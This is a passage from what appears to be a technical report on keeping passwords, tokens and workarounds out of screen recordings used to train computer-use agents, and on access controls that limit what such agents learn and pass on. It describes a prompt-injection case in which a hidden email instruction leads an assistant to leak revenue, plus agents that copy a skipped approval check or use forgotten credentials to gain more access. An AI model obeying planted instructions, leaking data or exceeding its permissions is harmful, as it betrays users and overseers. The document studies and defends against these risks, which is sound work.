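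A company can also search the recording's text for secrets, then use the accessibility tree (the recorder's list of on-screen elements) to work out where to mask them in the images. Where that fails, a small image detector is at least fast enough to use. Beaumont's takes about 0.285 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, so the 109,735 snapshots in Iyamu's two-month recording would take less than nine hours.

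Once the software has found an item, it has to hide the item. Wang and colleagues compared four methods of doing this on regions that people had marked by hand. They asked two models to recover the hidden items. They also scored, from 0 to 4, how closely seven models' plans for the next step matched the plans the same models made from the original screen.

| Method | Items Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not recover | Items Qwen3-VL could not recover | Similarity of plans |
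|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 93.4% | 98.1% | 1.97 |
| Mosaic | 94.0% | 98.5% | 2.06 |
| Random blocks | 88.2% | 87.1% | 2.11 |
| Replacement text | 81.2% | 87.4% | 1.79 |

A model cannot read text covered by a black rectangle. According to Wang and colleagues, the items recovered when black rectangles were used were mostly ones the annotators had failed to mark. Mosaic did equally well in this test, but specialised software can sometimes reconstruct pixelated text in a known font, so black rectangles are safer for passwords. The test itself may partly explain the low planning score for replacement text, since a plan that mentions a replacement name will differ from one that mentions the original.

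Masking also made it harder for models to click in the right place. On 970 Android screenshots, black rectangles reduced the accuracy of three leading models from about 97% to between 71% and 78%. Those masks covered all kinds of personal information, and the models had not been trained on masked screens. Hiding only passwords and keys should reduce accuracy much less.

### Twenty copies of one password

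A detector's average recall can give a misleading idea of how safe a password is, because administrators use the same passwords again and again. Suppose a detector catches 98% of appearances, and one password appears 20 times in the recordings. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

To bring this below 1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.95% of appearances.

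In practice, the misses are often not independent. The administrator types the password at the same prompt every morning, so the detector processes the same string in the same context, and if it misses the password once, it will probably miss it again. As the table of clues above illustrates, the detector is much more likely each day to miss a password that always appears without a clue than one that always follows the word "password".

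In the extreme case, the detector catches every copy of 98% of passwords and no copies of the other 2%. The chance that any copy of a particular password survives then falls from 33% to 2%, but if one copy survives, all 20 do. In OpenAI's screen-reading experiment, four appearances were enough for a hidden code to reach the maximum exposure score in two of the four models. The chance that at least four of the 20 copies survive is about 0.06% if the detector misses each copy independently, but 2% in the extreme case, which is more than 30 times as high.

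A second pass can remove many of the secrets that the detector misses. Whenever the detector finds a secret, the software should search every recording for the same string and remove every copy. If a secret appears 20 times and the detector's misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 copies is negligible. The second pass doesn't help if the detector always misses all the copies of a secret together. The company then needs a different source of information, such as the exact passwords stored in its password manager.

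Even an exact search for a password can miss a copy. If the administrator mistypes a character and corrects it, the raw keystroke log contains the wrong character and a backspace in the middle of the password. The software should therefore reconstruct the final text before searching it.

### The trap in cleaning one channel

An image-redaction tool cleans only the screenshots in a recording, but the training targets can contain the same secrets and need to be cleaned separately. Suppose a payroll administrator has a settings file open beside the terminal and types the database token while reading it from the file. The screenshot shows the token before she types it, and the training target also contains the token.

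| What the company cleans | Screenshot (input) | Typed action (target) | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Token | Token | The model learns mainly to copy from the screen |
| Screenshot only | Mask | Token | The model has to memorise the token |
| Target only | Token | Placeholder | Training does not reward the model for producing the token, but the recording still exposes it |
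| Both | Mask | Placeholder | The model has no token to learn |

Masking a secret only in the screenshot recreates the condition in which Schwarzschild and colleagues found the most memorisation. So does replacing a secret with `[redacted]` in a text input but leaving it in the answer.

This can also happen by accident if separate tools clean the two channels. Suppose one tool masks 95% of the tokens in screenshots and another removes 90% of those in typed text, and their misses are unrelated. The share of tokens that end up hidden in the input but present in the target is:

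0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%

Improving only the image tool would raise this figure. A better design combines the detections, so that when a token is found in any channel, it is removed from all of them. These channels include the clipboard data, the accessibility tree, the terminal output, transcripts of narration, and descriptions another model wrote for the training examples.

Those descriptions may need closer checking for names than for API keys. In a small test of 25 tasks in *ScreenLeak*, three leading models did not repeat API keys shown on the screen, but they often repeated the names of companies and internal code projects.

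### What to put in a secret's place

The software can replace the token with a placeholder, which keeps the administrator's command complete. For example, it can change the typed action to `write("login --token {{payroll_db_token}}")` and put the same placeholder wherever the token appeared on the screen. If the software deleted the token instead, the agent might learn to run the command without one.

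A model trained on this example can memorise only the placeholder label. It learns that the command needs the payroll database token, and when it later produces the label, a separate program can supply the real value. This follows from how training works, but it still needs to be tested on real administrators' tasks.

Sensitive details can also be replaced with realistic fakes. In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared records of AI agents doing real software and office work for use in training. Their software replaced passwords, keys, private file paths, IP addresses and internal domain names with random values of the same type. Each value kept the same replacement throughout a record, including in the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output.

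Replacing a secret with the same fake value everywhere preserves the link between where the secret appears and where someone uses it. If the token in the settings file and the token in the command both become `k7Rm2`, the model can still learn to copy the token from the file, which it can't do if they become different strings. When the real secret was never on the screen, a label is safer than a fake. A fake would teach the model to make up a password, and an agent that tries invented passwords on a live system may lock the account.

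Server names can also be replaced consistently, but the choice is harder. If every recording gives `jump02` a different false name, the agent cannot reveal the real one, but it also cannot learn how to reach the payroll database, so the company has to decide whether it wants the agent to know the route.

### Human review and the original file

People should check the software's work, especially for workarounds, which secret scanners aren't designed to detect. The administrator who made the recording is the best first reviewer because she knows where she typed the token and why she switched off the approval check. She has also already seen everything in the recording, so her review doesn't expose its contents to anyone else.

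Even careful reviewers miss some private text. Ten annotators labelled the same group of tasks for *GUIGuard-Bench*, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The final labels were also checked by a senior annotator and compared with a model's suggestions, but still omitted some of the private text that other models later found.

Reviewing everything would also take too long. At five seconds per image, one person would need about 152 hours to look through Iyamu's two months of snapshots. It is more practical for people to check every screen that the software changed or was unsure about, along with a random sample of the rest, since only the sample can reveal what the software missed entirely.

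After the review, the company should delete the original recording and its backups, but it then can't rerun the cleaning when a better detector comes out or an engineer finds a mistake. Keeping the originals for a short, fixed period is a reasonable compromise, as long as someone deletes them when that period ends.

The company must also delete any table that links placeholders to the real values, because a labelled list of passwords is more useful to a thief than the recordings. Peng and colleagues kept replacements consistent only within each record, so software that works this way can delete the table after finishing each record. Keeping replacements consistent across months of recordings would require storing the table for longer. Before deleting the table, the company can use it to decide which secrets to change.

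### Discarding more than the secret

Since no detector finds everything, a company may prefer to throw away more data than it needs to. *TRAJLONG* and Iyamu's *Activity Frames* approach this differently.

Peng and colleagues replaced individual secrets, but they discarded a whole record if it contained prominent company identifiers or involved internal documents. They also discarded a record if a language model judged that the task concerned sensitive personal information or a confidential project. This check can catch a task whose subject is sensitive, even after every name and password has been removed.

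A model with 14 billion weights did better on all 12 agent tests when its training included a stage on the data left after filtering. But Peng and colleagues don't report how many records they discarded or compare the result with training on the unfiltered data, so it is unknown whether discarding records made the model worse, or by how much.

Applied literally to administrators, their rules would discard almost everything, because nearly every recording of internal systems contains company identifiers. A company would need narrower grounds, such as a secret that the software could not fully remove or a security control that someone switched off. It would also need a precise detector. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless string in 1,000, and a typical session contains 500 strings. If a single alarm is enough to discard a session, the share of clean sessions lost is:

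1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The losses would also be skewed toward long, difficult repairs, which contain more strings and more secrets, so the agent would learn mostly from short, routine jobs. That is a problem if the company wants help with outages, but it may be acceptable if the company would rather leave those repairs to people.

*Activity Frames* leaves out all typed text by default, so it doesn't rely on a filter that could miss an unusually formatted password. Iyamu makes this a requirement of the format, and software that follows it can include typed text only if the operator explicitly chooses to. A typical entry might record that the user spent 18 minutes on LinkedIn, viewed a certain profile, and made 214 key presses and 31 clicks.

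Keeping only the number of keys pressed, not the text typed, removes much of what an agent could learn from a system administrator. Typing made up only about a tenth of the actions in OpenCUA's Ubuntu recordings, but in a terminal the typed text is the command, and an agent cannot learn a command from its key count. The approach suits an agent that needs to remember what its user did, or to learn a task done mainly with the mouse. It protects only the output, so the company still has to protect the raw records, which contain window titles and full web addresses.

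A company could set its recording software to keep only typed command names and standard options from an approved list, and to replace all other typed text with placeholders. The software would also remove an unfamiliar password, because it isn't on the list. The agent would lose some harmless details, such as file names, but it would still see which commands the administrator used and in what order. For terminal recordings, this seems better than discarding whole sessions or dropping all typed text.

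### Testing the cleaning with canaries

A company can test its cleaning process with canaries, which are made-up secrets. Someone types, pastes and displays them on an ordinary work computer while the recorder runs, so that they pass through every channel. After cleaning, the company searches all the output for them, including text in images. This test needs no training and checks the whole process, including whether a canary removed from the screenshot remains in the target.

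A perfect score means less than it seems to. If the process removes all 100 canaries, its true miss rate could still be 3%, because a process that misses 3% would remove all 100 about 5% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

It would take about 3,000 canaries to show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. They would also have to resemble the real secrets. People who design canaries tend to think of the same formats as people who design detectors, so the test should include passwords that staff might choose, encoded keys, and strings that the terminal splits across two lines.

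The company can also leave some canaries in the cleaned data, train a trial model, and test whether it memorised them. The result depends on when the canaries appear and which others accompany them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that a code that one set of questions fails to recover may still be recoverable with another. Extra canaries can also strengthen a model's memory of other secrets, so the company should remove them all before training the model it intends to use.

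Canaries are least helpful for checking whether workarounds have been removed. A company can plant a made-up server name and search for it afterwards, but a workaround such as a skipped approval has no string to search for.

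## Which access controls limit what an observing agent can learn and pass on?

Access controls can keep many secrets out of a recording, which leaves fewer to remove when the recording is cleaned. They can also limit who benefits from what the agent learns.

### Secret injection

With secret injection, a separate program supplies a secret to the system that needs it, so neither the person nor the agent sees it. If the payroll administrator's company used injection for the job scheduler, her login would work like this:

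1. The company stores the service account's password in a vault, an encrypted store for secrets, along with the scheduler's web address.
2. The administrator opens the scheduler and asks to sign in as the service account.
3. The injection program checks that she may use the account and that the page really is the scheduler.
4. The program fetches the password and submits it.
5. The recorder logs only that she signed in as the payroll service account.

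The password never reaches the operator's clipboard, so the recorder can't capture it there. An agent trained on this recording learns to ask for a login, and asking still works after the password changes.

If the program fills in the password on the recorded computer, a recorder that reads the page's contents might capture it, and anyone who clicks a "show password" button will put it on the screen. It is safer to have a program on another machine add the password after the request has left the recorded computer.

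Microsoft offers a form of credential injection in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. The product's computer-use feature became generally available on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Computer-Use Agents Hit GA* (2026). Microsoft's *Computer use*, documentation from the preview period, explains that the agent's builder enters a username, a password, and the website or application they are for. When that website or application shows a sign-in prompt, the software uses the stored login. Microsoft can store the password itself, or the customer can keep it in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets, and put only the secret's name in the agent's settings. Microsoft states that the credentials "are never exposed to the AI model", but it gives no test results.

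A vault also makes passwords easier to change. Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Key Vault credentials for desktop flow connections (preview)* describes the same arrangement in a related automation product, where colleagues can use a credential without being able to read it. When someone updates the secret in the vault, every connection that uses it updates too. Fear of breaking something is one of the main reasons companies leave exposed secrets in place, and automatic updates remove it.

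The biggest gap for administrators is the terminal. Microsoft warns that the feature might not support password fields in command-line programs or in Citrix, which displays applications running on a remote machine. The payroll administrator would therefore need a different tool for her database token, such as a small program that fetches the token from the vault and passes it to the database software. She would type only the token's name. An agent working under the same account might still be able to print the token from the database software's settings, so here too it is safer to keep the secret on a separate machine.

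Injection hides nothing else on the screen. Copilot Studio can save screenshots of everything an agent does, and those would still show `jump02`. Customers can choose to log without screenshots, and can keep the logs for as little as seven days or indefinitely.

### Credentials that expire or cannot be copied

Some secrets will get into recordings anyway, so it helps if they soon stop working. The login system issues a short-lived credential for a single task or session, and the credential expires minutes or hours later.

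The earlier illustration of 1,000 people, each recording one session a day, produced 184 sessions with a credential in 40 days, or 4.6 a day. If each session exposes one credential and those credentials last for a year, a thief who copies the recordings on the last day gets up to 184 that work. If each credential lasts an hour and they appear evenly over an eight-hour day, the average number working at any moment is:

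4.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.6

At night there would be none. A model trained the following week could memorise every one of these credentials without giving anyone access.

People often obtain short-lived credentials with a password that lasts for years. If the recorder captures that password, a thief can use it to get new credentials.

Hardware-backed sign-in keeps an observing agent from learning a login it could reuse or pass on. The administrator carries a small device, or uses a chip in her laptop, that holds a private key and never releases it. When she logs in, the server sends a random number, the device signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A recording of the login shows only that she touched the device, and it can't be used to log in again because the server sends a different number each time.

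The same idea can protect the token she receives after logging in. Most tokens work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which each request must also carry a fresh signature made with a private key. A token copied from a recording is useless without that key. IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, guidance for identity professionals, also favours tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and tied to one client, but notes that some organisations may not be ready for the most secure options. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

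These methods work better for people than for old service accounts. The payroll scheduler may accept only a fixed password, and replacing it could take much longer than setting up injection. The agent also can't touch the administrator's device, so it needs its own way to log in. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for hardware-backed sign-in, is in the early stages of considering devices and keys for agents.

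### Practising on a copy

A company can avoid exposing any real secrets to the agent by recording demonstrations on a copy of the system. Engineers build a second scheduler and database, fill them with invented employees, and create accounts that work nowhere else. They then cause a fault on purpose, such as leaving a lock behind after a failed payroll run, and record an administrator fixing it.

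Any password in this recording is harmless unless someone has reused a real one. The company can let the model memorise it, share the recording with annotators, and skip much of the cleaning. But if the engineers build the copy from a backup of the real system, they may also copy real passwords and keys, which they should replace before anyone records.

Even practice accounts can contain details that identify people. Yoon and colleagues trained an agent in a free Slack workspace and withheld the recordings of its attempts until they could remove account details.

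It is harder to predict what the agent will learn from a copy about the old server and the skipped check. If the engineers reproduce `jump02` under its real name, the recording reveals the route. If they leave it out, the agent never learns how to reach the database. The administrator will probably not skip the approval check, because her colleague is awake and nobody's salary depends on the repair. In that case, the agent learns the official procedure, which may be what the company wants, but not what to do when nobody can approve the job.

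### Learning from manuals

MAGE, a system by Yoon and colleagues, learns from manuals instead of recordings. When the agent receives a task, the software finds the relevant sections of the manual and another model turns them into a step-by-step plan. For training, a model generates tasks from the manual and the agent attempts each one several times. A third model uses the last five screenshots to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that worked.

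The table shows the share of tasks that two small agents completed before and after this process. The OSWorld tasks covered three office programs, an image editor and a code editor.

| Agent | OSWorld: before | OSWorld: after | Slack: before | Slack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 (7 billion weights) | 36.8% | 47.3% | 26.7% | 49.3% |
| EvoCUA (8 billion weights) | 47.5% | 53.7% | 32.7% | 51.3% |

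The gains were largest in Slack, which the agents had probably seen less of in training. This is encouraging for a company with unusual software, although the Slack test had only 30 tasks and a model judged the results.

Reading the manual during the task helped more than training on it. In the spreadsheet program, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 34.0% of tasks with both training and plans, 25.5% with plans alone, 14.9% with training alone, and 14.5% without either. A company could get much of the benefit without training a model.

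The process also takes little time and money. Adapting an agent to one application took an average of about 47 hours on three high-end processors and $38 in fees for other models, while OpenCUA's dataset took 634 annotators six months. But this comparison understates the human work MAGE relies on, because UI-TARS had already learned to use a computer from recordings that human annotators corrected. Manuals replaced only the demonstrations for the new application.

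An administrator's repairs are harder than these tasks. The payroll repair involved a browser, a password manager, a terminal and a remote server, while Yoon and colleagues left out manual sections on file sharing and on work that involved other applications or outside resources. They also point out that manuals can differ from the user's software because of its version, settings or permissions.

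### Do demonstrations need real systems?

The main objection to copies and manuals is that they leave out much of what is particular to one company. A copy also contains only the faults its builders thought of, and real outages often involve faults nobody expected.

The payroll repair suggests that the objection is partly right. Most of the steps, including reading the scheduler's error, testing the login and clearing the lock, would look the same on a copy of the system. Only the route through `jump02` and the lack of anyone to approve the job at night depended on the real system. An engineer could write down the route in two lines of a runbook, an internal repair manual. The lack of a night approver is a staffing problem, which managers should solve instead of leaving an agent to infer a solution.

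Writing a runbook is also safer than recording an administrator at work, because the writer has to decide to include each fact and a colleague can read the result in minutes. But administrators aren't always aware of everything they know, and a recording may capture a quick check that they make out of habit and would never think to write down.

No published experiment appears to have compared agents trained on the same administrative repairs in a copy and in the real system, so it is unclear how much agents gain from training in the real one. Until someone runs that comparison, a sensible default is to use copies and runbooks for routine work and to record real repairs only where those fall short, with injection in place and the administrator reviewing the result.

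### The confused deputy

Even an agent that never saw a password can give people access they should not have. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user entered the billing file's name. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

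Hardy argues that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more in future. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have needed to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but would not have had one.

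An agent that learned from an administrator and runs under the administrator's account is in the same position as the compiler. If a junior analyst who can't edit the payroll scheduler asks the agent to restart a job, the scheduler treats the request as the administrator's. The default setting in Copilot Studio's preview created this situation, and Microsoft warned that anyone using a shared agent with that setting "can act with the original author's access on the configured machine". The alternative setting uses the requester's own login.

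The analyst can also get information without the agent doing anything on a protected system. When someone runs a Copilot Studio agent in a chat, the software shows them screenshots from the machine the agent is using, which may include pages they could not open themselves. An agent can also answer a question from memory.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of a research group that shares an agent. The agent learns one scientist's preferred crystallography methods and writes them into a playbook, a set of notes the whole group can use. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished research. Nobody attacked the agent, which had saved whatever made it better at its job. An entry such as "reach the payroll database through `jump02`"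 would spread the same way.

Companies have three main ways to limit what an observing agent can learn and pass on: separating agents by clearance, labeling data, and giving the agent its own identity with narrow rights.

### Separating agents by clearance

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. The model then can't reveal memorised training data to anyone who wasn't already allowed to read it.

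The drawback is that each added document can shrink the group of permitted users. In this example, everyone in IT may see recordings of password resets, but only the database team may see payroll repairs and only the network team may see firewall changes.

| Recordings in the training data | Who may use the model |
|---|---|
| Password resets | Help desk, database team and network team |
| Password resets and payroll repairs | Database team |
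| Password resets, payroll repairs and firewall changes | Nobody |

Small gaps in access add up quickly. If each administrator may see 99% of the recordings, and the gaps are unrelated, the share who may see all of 500 recordings is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

In practice people get access by team, so the gaps overlap and the result is less severe. Bhatt and colleagues use this overlap to look for a good compromise between the number of users and the number of documents. For each existing access list, their software finds every document that all the listed users may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It picks the combination with the most user-document pairs. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own data.

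A company can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each team and load it on top of a shared model, so it does not need a full model for each team. It can also store skills and memories by team.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to documents that an agent looks up while working, so everyone involved in the conversation must be allowed to read them. They argue that checking the agent's answer afterwards is too late. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message for her email assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. The assistant suggests 7 May, Alice sees nothing wrong, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million. A filter that searched the reply for financial data would find none.

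The rule works only if the access lists are right, and Meta's misconfigured lists show how badly it can fail when they are wrong. Recordings need particular care because a folder's permissions may not match the sensitivity of the recordings in it. If the whole IT department can open the payroll recording, the rule lets all of them use the model, even though only a few should have the database token. People also change jobs, so a company must recheck who may use each model. The paper did not measure leakage. Its guarantee is deduced from assumptions and holds only where they do.

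Other researchers keep one model for everyone and try to control what it tells each person. *Permit* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity according to the user's permissions. In a medical test with four permission levels, it cut leakage from 9.0% to 0.0% on a Llama model and from 42.2% to 2.5% on a Qwen model. The 42.2% came from a simpler method that states the user's permissions in the prompt, so prompting alone is not a dependable control. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar adjustment that needs no training.

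These methods are much more convenient than separate models. A small leakage rate may be acceptable for general business information, but it is too high for an administrator's password, which an attacker needs to obtain only once. The restricted material also remains in the weights, as it does after unlearning, so anyone with a copy of the model may be able to bypass the adjustment.

### Labels that follow the data

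Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as software uses it. One useful label is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

If Ana and Ben may read the payroll settings, and Ana, Ben and Carla may read the scheduler's log, then a note that draws on both is labelled for Ana and Ben only. Before the agent sends the note to anyone, a separate program that does not rely on the agent's judgement compares the recipient with the label. If the agent tries to send the note to Carla, the program blocks it or asks someone to approve it. *SafeFlow* (2026), for example, has a label for access to credentials and can block any path from that access to an outside recipient. A model cannot remove a label by writing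 an explanation.

A second kind of label records whether data came from a trusted source. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, as Bob did. The system can then block an agent that has read an untrusted web page from changing important files.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) builds labels into the shell that runs an agent's terminal commands. It tracks which files each command reads and which servers it contacts. It holds back file changes until it has checked them, and it stores the labels with the files, so the labels still apply weeks later in a different session. A shared playbook needs this so that a note made from restricted material stays restricted.

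The researchers compared FLOWSH with three sandboxes, which restrict an agent with fixed lists of allowed files and websites, and with a simpler labelling system that treated the output of every command as confidential and untrusted. The table covers 17 office tasks, each run three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. One version of the test had a perfect approver who answered every request for permission, and the other had no approver. For the attacks, the researchers assumed as a worst case that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it had read the hidden instructions.

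| Defence | Tasks completed, with approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

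The drop in approval requests matters because people stop reading them. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of the requests from its coding agent. On a separate set of 89 terminal tasks, which are closer to an administrator's work, FLOWSH made fewer requests than the sandbox that allows everything (0.4 versus 9.7 per completed task) but also completed fewer tasks (67.8% versus 77.5%).

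FLOWSH took 17% to 34% longer than that sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens. This overhead is moderate, given that *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the overhead of existing methods as substantial. The bigger drawback is that when nobody can approve requests, FLOWSH fails most runs that mix untrusted and confidential data. It completed only 6 of those 27 runs, compared with all 24 of the runs that did not mix them. An administrator mixes the two when searching the web for an error message while reading internal settings.

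These results do not show that FLOWSH would stop the junior analyst. The policy that Kim and colleagues tested lets an agent send confidential data anywhere as long as it has read nothing untrusted, on the assumption that the request then reflects what a trusted user wants. The analyst's request contains no hidden instructions, so it could pass. Kim and colleagues note that a company can remove this exception, but they expect more approval requests and fewer completed tasks if it does. They did not measure either effect.

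Labels also tend to become too strict. After an agent has read 20 files, there may be nobody allowed to read all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and recommends using labels in addition to least privilege. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) discusses a partial remedy in which a second, isolated model reads the sensitive or untrusted material so that the main agent's label does not change.

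Labels can replace separation for notes and skills, but not for a model trained on the recordings. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies the labels of everything a model reads to everything it writes, because nobody can trace exactly which input influenced which output. If a company applies the same reasoning to training, every answer from a fine-tuned model must carry the combined label of all its training data. Only people allowed to read all of that data may then see the answers, which is the same rule as Bhatt and colleagues'.

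Bhattarai and Vu propose solving the playbook problem by labeling everything the agent saves. By default, their design would forbid the agent from saving one user's material where others can read it. They set targets for the design, including blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but have not tested whether it meets them.

### An identity for the agent

The third approach is to give the agent its own account. NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. It criticises the common practice of giving an agent a person's login. When an agent uses the administrator's account, the company's records can't show which of them made a change.

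To prevent the confused deputy problem, the system should allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The junior analyst isn't allowed to edit the scheduler, so the agent can't edit it for the analyst. The administrator is allowed to, but the agent still can't edit it for the administrator if its own account lacks that permission. The company can narrow the agent's access further by issuing a token for a single task, such as restarting one payroll job before 7 a.m. This token is close to Hardy's capability, since it both identifies the job and grants permission to restart it.

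Restricting the permissions of the agent's account is the only one of the three approaches that directly limits workarounds. If the account can't change the approval setting, the agent can't switch it off, however often it has seen the administrator do so. The payroll job will then sometimes wait until morning, unless the company arranges for someone to approve it at night.

Giving an agent an identity with narrow rights does not stop it from revealing what it learned by watching an administrator, because answering questions requires no permission from the scheduler or the database. The restriction also fails if the agent knows a password for a more powerful account. NIST warns that agents looking for a way to finish a task may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An observing agent may already have such a credential in its notes or weights.

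Official guidance is still developing. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how least privilege should work for agents and whether a person may see an answer that combines several sources. NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and the NCCoE invites comments on *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* on a rolling basis.

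### The payroll repair, item by item

The table shows how each control would affect the four sensitive items in the payroll recording. These effects are inferred from how the controls work, since nobody has tested them together on an administrator's recordings.

| Control | Service-account password | Database token | `jump02` | Skipped approval check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret injection | Keeps it out | Keeps it out if the tool works in a terminal | No effect | No effect |
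| Short-lived credentials | No effect unless the scheduler accepts them | Token expires before training | No effect | No effect |
| Hardware-backed sign-in | No effect on a fixed password | Copied token is useless if tied to a key | No effect | No effect |
| Practice copy | Recording contains a fake | Recording contains a fake | Hidden if the copy uses another name | Less likely to happen |
| Manuals | Absent | Absent | Absent unless someone adds it | Absent unless someone adds it |
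| Separation by clearance | Limits who can ask for it | Limits who can ask for it | Limits who can ask about it | Limits who gets an agent with the habit |
| Labels | Restrict notes and skills, not weights | Restrict notes and skills, not weights | Restrict notes and skills, not weights | Can require review before an agent uses the skill |
| Agent's own identity | No protection if the agent knows it | No protection if the agent knows it | Agent can't log in without permission | Agent can't change the setting |

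The last cell in the labels row depends on a use that Kim and colleagues did not test. A company could mark every new skill as untrusted until someone reviews it. The agent could still read the skill, but would need approval before making any important change based on it.

Injection and a separate identity are a good pair of controls to start with. Injection keeps passwords away from the agent, so it can't use them to get around the limits on its own account. Those limits also address the skipped check, which injection does not. Neither control requires the company to sort its recordings by clearance or label every file. A company that has already trained an agent on uncleaned recordings should change the exposed passwords first, because limiting the agent's account offers little protection while the old passwords still work.

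`jump02` is still the hardest item. Even if the agent can't log in to the server, it can describe the route to someone who can. Separation and labels reduce the number of people who can ask the agent about it, but the database team still could, and so could anyone who took over one of their accounts. The company therefore has to restrict the server itself or shut it down.
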